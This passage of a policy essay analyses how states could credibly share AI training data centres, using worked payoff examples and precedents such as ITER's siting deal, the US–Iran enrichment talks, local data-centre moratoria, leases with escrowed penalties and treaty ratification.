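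Bans elsewhere also strengthen a data-centre host's bargaining position. In the earlier example, members had spent 100 on a site and could recover 40 by moving the chips, so the host could demand almost 60. If moratoria left few places to move the chips and members could recover only 20, the host could demand almost 80. The National Law Review reports early signs that operating sites and fully approved capacity are becoming more valuable for the same reason.

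Voters in Perry, Ohio, protected themselves against the opposite danger, a company that wins tax breaks and then fails to deliver. Developers that want the tax breaks must first post a bond guaranteeing the jobs and tax revenue they promise. The bond is a hostage in the commercial sense, and it works because an American court can decide whether the developer has forfeited it.

### A stake that arrives too late

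Delay does less visible harm than revocation. Two days before Trump's press conference, Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the densest concentrations of data centres in the country, announced it would pause final decisions on certain applications for up to 12 months. At least one measure in Kansas goes much further. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), it imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

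The Global Times cites estimates that an American data centre takes more than three years to complete, while a comparable 100-megawatt project in China takes about 12 months. In the example above, a secure site that opens in three years is worth 73 to a member today. A one-year pause reduces that value to 66, and a two-year pause reduces it to 59, which is less than the 60 the member would gain by leaving.

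Those figures assume that the gain from leaving stays the same. If a breakthrough is approaching, the leader's gain from going alone grows while its partners wait for their shared sites to open. Meanwhile, the leader can keep using the data centres it already has, most of which are at home. It could therefore already prefer to leave by the time the shared sites open.

An agreement could reduce the harm by delaying members' other obligations until the machines are running. If partners had to stop their own frontier training only once a shared site was operating, they would not be giving it up for a building that might never open. But the agreement would then restrain nobody during the delay.

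### When countries compete for the site

Governments have fought hard to be hosts, even though local opposition makes hosting look like a burden. In December 2003, the six partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, could not agree on where to build it, and the dispute lasted 18 months. The EU, Russia and China wanted Cadarache in France, while Japan, the United States and South Korea wanted Rokkasho in northern Japan.

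Europe and Japan settled their dispute over where to build the ITER fusion reactor by first agreeing on what the losing candidate would get. They agreed on the roles of the host and the losing candidate in May 2005, and the partners chose Cadarache, in France, in June. Europe would pay half the construction cost and the other five partners 10% each. Japan would get 20% of the staff posts, about 20% of the industrial contracts, Europe's support for a Japanese director-general, and research facilities in Japan, partly funded by Europe.

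Agreeing on the package first gave each side a reason to make it fair, because neither could be sure which part it would receive. An AI project could use the same procedure, but it would have more to compensate for, because a country that seized a data centre might get a working model. Seizing the ITER site would only yield a reactor the country could not easily finish without parts from its partners.

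In 2025, the United States and Iran disagreed about where to put a shared uranium enrichment plant. They were discussing a regional consortium, which might give Iran reactor fuel without a purely national enrichment programme. Iran was willing to consider a plant on its own soil but not one abroad. Trump said he would not allow Iran to enrich uranium at all.

Each side based its position on what the other could do with the plant. A plant in Iran might have helped the government build a bomb if Iran expelled its partners. If the plant were abroad, the host could have refused to supply Iran, as France did over Eurodif. More jobs or contracts would not have removed either danger. The plant's location was still unsettled when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks.

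A site for AI would raise both problems, since its host could keep the machines for itself and cut off everyone else. A dispute between the United States and China over where to put a shared training cluster would therefore be more like the dispute over enrichment than the one over ITER.

China also offered to host an institution in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and China suggested Shanghai as its seat. The host of a secretariat can influence its staff and agenda and decide who gets a visa, but a secretariat has little that the host could seize. Members can also meet elsewhere. When the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa in 1988, the UN General Assembly moved a debate to Geneva so that he could speak.

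The choice of Shanghai probably affects who joins more than who stays. The United States is unlikely to accept an AI organisation based in China, given how firmly Trump's science adviser rejects global governance. Countries might then choose between a Chinese-led organisation and an American-led one, and members expelled from one could readily join the other. If the Shanghai organisation supplied its members with computing power, the location of the machines would matter much more than the location of the secretariat.

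After the midterms, Chinese internet users joked that American companies should solve their planning problems with "US data, computing in China". The Global Times presented cheap power and fast construction as serious reasons for cooperation, but called the idea "far from reality" and blamed American security policy.

Taken literally, the joke describes an American hostage in China, but the Chinese government would be tempted to keep it. The Global Times mentions safeguards for data and intellectual property, but none against seizure. American export controls would in any case keep the best chips out.

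### What would make a contested site safer?

Compensation of the kind that settled where ITER would be built can win a country's consent, but it does little to deter the host from breaking the agreement later. Suppose an American host's partners have a stake of 15 and fear a 20% chance of losing it, so the host pays them 3 at the start to cover their expected loss. The payment does not reduce what the host would gain from a seizure, because the host has already spent the money. To be deterred, the host would have to lose something at the time of the breach.

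A lease can set such a penalty. In the example with a 15% yearly chance of revocation, the site was worth 43. If the host had to pay the member 31 whenever it revoked the site, and the member lost the right to that payment by leaving, the site would be worth just over 60, enough to keep the member from leaving. The penalty would also discourage the host from revoking the site. But a government could refuse to pay, so a neutral party would have to hold the money in advance, much as Perry requires of its developers.

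Without a deposit, a long lease offers limited protection. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, although the Suez Canal Company's concession ran until 1968. The shareholders eventually received compensation, but they did not get the canal back. For AI, the last few years of a long lease may be worth very little if a decisive breakthrough comes first. A five-year lease that nobody could cancel would be better than a 50-year lease that the host could end with a year's notice.

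Using several sites spreads the risk of revocation without reducing it. If a project has five sites, each with an independent 15% chance of revocation in a given year, it has a 56% chance of losing at least one that year but almost no chance of losing them all. If members could replace each lost site within a year, they would have about 85% of their computing power on average. Membership would then be worth about 85 before the cost of the replacements, well above the 60 needed. This depends on finding new hosts quickly, which moratoria at home and a tax on building abroad would prevent.

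Building at several sites also means dealing with several electorates. In Queensland, a proposed data centre with the American AI company Anthropic as its main tenant drew 595 public submissions opposing it or asking for delay, and only two expressing outright support, according to Information Age. There have also been complaints in Finland, where Google began clearing forest without the required environmental assessments and admitted that it had fallen short of its own standards, according to Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*.

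Treaty status could protect a site from local votes. Under the American constitution, treaties override state law. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1920, when it upheld a treaty on migratory birds over Missouri's objections. But some treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so senators from both parties would have to vote to overrule towns whose position most of their constituents share.

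Such a treaty could usefully borrow its withdrawal terms from the ITER agreement. Members could withdraw once the treaty had been in force for ten years, but they would still owe their contribution to construction. The host could not withdraw at all, so the party with the most control would have the stricter obligation. Congress could still override the treaty, but these terms would make any reversal public and slow.

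Building on federal land is a quicker way to get around local opposition, because local planning rules have much less force there. In July 2025, the US Energy Department selected four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge. However, the machines would then be on property owned by the federal government, which is the party most likely to seize them from foreign partners.

A neutral host would have less reason to take sides, but it might not be able to protect the data centre from other governments' influence. The Cloud Act, a 2018 American law, lets American officials demand data from companies based in the United States even if the data is stored abroad. Digi24's *Marco Rubio le cere diplomaților săi să apere legea*, citing Reuters, reports that Secretary of State Rubio told diplomats on 23 November to defend the law against foreign critics. A data centre in Switzerland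 with an American operator would therefore be partly within American reach. The operator and the supplier of replacement chips would have to be neutral too.

The neutral host would also need protection against retaliation by the countries using its site. Belgium hesitated to use Russia's reserves partly because it feared bearing the consequences alone. A small country hosting a shared AI cluster would want its partners to promise in advance to share the burden of any lawsuits, sanctions or attacks that followed if it enforced the agreement. Without that promise, its voters would have a good reason to reject the site.

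### Could a public fight make a promise stronger?

A host country that approves a site after open debate may be more reliable than one that approves it without any. Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that involving legislatures can make international promises more credible. A government that consults its parliament learns early what it can deliver, and its partners can follow the debate.

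Suppose half of all potential hosts are firm, with a 5% yearly chance of revoking a site, and half are shaky, with a 25% chance. A site is worth 69 in a firm country and 31 in a shaky one. A member that cannot tell them apart would value a site at 50, too little to outweigh a gain of 60 from leaving the agreement. Suppose each host then holds a contested vote, which firm hosts win 80% of the time and shaky hosts 20%. Four out of five winners are firm, so a site in a country that has won is worth about 61, just enough to keep the member in the agreement.

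The improvement comes from the hosts that lose the vote. If every host could expect to win, the vote would provide no new information and the site would still be worth 50. The Philippine Senate's rejection of the Subic Bay treaty hurt the US Navy, which already had a base there, but a new project is much better off being refused before construction than after it.

Approval from voters would probably last longer than approval from a council. In Wilmington and Piqua, officials approved rezoning or a project and voters then punished or overruled them, so a partner should not treat a council's consent as final. Grove City, another Ohio town, now requires a citywide vote on large developments, which will make approval harder to get but also harder to dismiss as a secret deal. There is no good test of this yet. The only vote on 3 November that did not favour limits was in Harwood, North Dakota,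 where residents rejected a new review requirement, which is weaker evidence of consent than approving a particular data centre.

At the national level, ratification has a mixed record of making agreements last. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor abandoned it in May 2018. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. It lasted until June 2002, when the United States left under the treaty's withdrawal clause. Ratification may have helped it survive for 30 years, but the Soviet Union's ability to respond in kind also helped, and the United States left about a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.
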